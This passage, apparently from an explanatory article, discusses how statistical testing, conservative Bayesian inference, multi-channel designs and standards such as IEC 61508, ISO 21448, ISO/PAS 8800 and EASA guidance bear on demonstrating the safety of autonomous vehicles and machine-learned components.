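The same applies to new cities. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026 and was preparing driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In a city where human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, Waymo would need to drive 15 million miles without a serious crash to show that its cars are no worse. It hadn't yet driven enough miles in Atlanta to show this. It had no serious crashes there, but cars as dangerous as the average human driver would have had about a 15% chance of the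 same record. The evidence from Atlanta is much stronger for crashes causing injuries of any severity, because these are more common. Waymo had about seven such crashes where human drivers would have had about 56.

Waymo had at least 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five areas. This is encouraging for the next city, but if each city counts as one trial, five successes are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 45%. Waymo also didn't choose its cities at random, and Denver's winters are very different from those in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

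### Adding prior evidence

The rule of three ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. A post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. Bayesian statistics can combine prior evidence from these precautions with the mileage, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which few engineers could honestly supply.

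Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below ε", and the method uses whichever distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result. In 2019 Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied it to road tests of autonomous vehicles. Let θ be the prior confidence that the death rate per mile is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

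θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn)).

In the worst case, all the doubt falls on failure rates just above p. A car with such a rate is unacceptable but can still drive for a long time without a failure.

If p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of p, the formula gives the mileage needed for 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
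|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row illustrates the main objection to the method, that its conclusions depend heavily on the prior. To claim 95% confidence after 10 million clean miles, a developer must have been 94.5% confident before driving any of them.

It is also unclear where such a prior would come from. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident probabilities are often wrong. The formula also assumes that the failure rate never changes. The post in the mailing-list discussion agrees with Philip Koopman that this assumption is normally wrong, but argues that the calculation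 is still useful as a check. A claim that fails the check even with a constant failure rate is certainly too optimistic. This is a good reason to use the method to expose weak claims, but not to rely on it for approval.

### Combining guarantees over time

A robot with a 99% chance of completing each episode without a failure has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 independent episodes without one. To have a 99% chance of completing all 100, it would need a failure probability of about one in 10,000 per episode. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 30,000 episodes without a failure, compared with 300 for a failure probability of one in 100.

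If the episodes are not independent, the chance of 100 clean episodes could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if one robot in a hundred has a fault that makes it fail every time.

A statistical guarantee also has a confidence level, which doesn't shrink in this way if one sample supports the claim for every episode. The claimed failure rate is then either right for all 100 episodes or, if the sample was misleading, wrong for all of them. With recalibrated margins, the confidence does shrink, because each episode uses a new sample that could be misleading.

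### Combining channels

Engineers often use two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. But if a shift in the environment, such as freezing fog, affects one demand in 10,000 and makes both channels fail, they fail together at least once in 10,000 demands. That is at least 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence, and making either channel more reliable in ordinary weather barely reduces it.

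Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Different programmers wrote 27 versions to the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two neural networks trained on the same images have even more in common, because neither was trained on what those images leave out.

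Testing can reveal this dependence only when joint failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, engineers would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low. To demonstrate a small joint failure rate directly, they would need as many hours without a joint failure as a single system would need without any failure to demonstrate the same rate.

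Pairing a learned channel with a simple one is easier to justify. Around 2010 Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems in which one channel is simple enough that it might contain no faults. If the learned channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities is more reasonable here because whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't depend on which demands the learned channel fails on. A verified fallback controller is a natural candidate for the simple channel, but it can still fail if worn brakes make its specification wrong.

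Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for doubt about a proof's assumptions by treating every breach of an assumption as a failure. If a proof gives a failure probability of one in a million, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its assumptions do not hold, the system's failure probability is at most about one in 1,000. Almost all of that bound comes from doubt about the assumptions.

### What standards accept

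IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), the standard's aim is to quantify risk and reduce it to an acceptable level, whereas engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go wrong. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with different failure targets for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and functions that act continuously. The table lists these targets and the failure-free record that the rule of three would require for each.

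| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Bensalem and colleagues point out that a classifier's error rate in operation is the same quantity as the standard's failures per demand, so learned components can be compared with these targets. The gate certified with 179 labelled answers was certified for an error rate of at most 10%, which is right at the limit of the standard's lowest level.

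For hardware, engineers meet the targets by calculating from the failure rates of the parts. For software, IEC 61508 relies mainly on development practices that become stricter with each level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini find it astonishing that users of the standard still disagree about what reliability they can claim by following its practices.

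A regulator can instead cap the reliability claimed for software. In the early 1990s, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

A camera system can misread a foggy scene without any fault in its hardware or code. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers such cases, where a system works as designed but cannot handle the situation. Developers have to find hazardous scenarios, including ones they did not foresee, and set their own targets for the remaining risk. They can use statistics to show that they have met a target, often one based on human accident rates, but they must also argue that the target is acceptable and that their search for unknown scenarios was thorough enough.

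ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this approach and the conventional rules for faults in vehicles to components that use AI. It covers data selection, training, testing and monitoring in operation, and leaves numerical limits to the developer. Its central product is an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the evidence, including test statistics, supports the safety requirements.

Civil aviation sets the strictest numerical limits on failure probability, but its software standards have long left them out. According to an earlier version of those standards, no method of estimating the probability of software errors gave results that could be trusted enough. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position as a demand for a very low failure probability, after which "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

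The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for more statistical evidence when software is machine-learned. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency expects applicants to quantify bounds on a model's performance on unseen data. Applicants must also argue that their data are complete and representative of the operational domain. The paper does not cover systems that continue to learn in operation. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

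Even a good bound of this kind falls far short of aviation's usual targets. An applicant with 3 million independent test images and no errors could claim an error rate of at most about one in a million per image. At that rate, a camera that takes ten images a second would make an error about every 28 hours. The rest of the aircraft has to tolerate those errors, so the applicant must also show that the backup does not fail in the same conditions as the camera.
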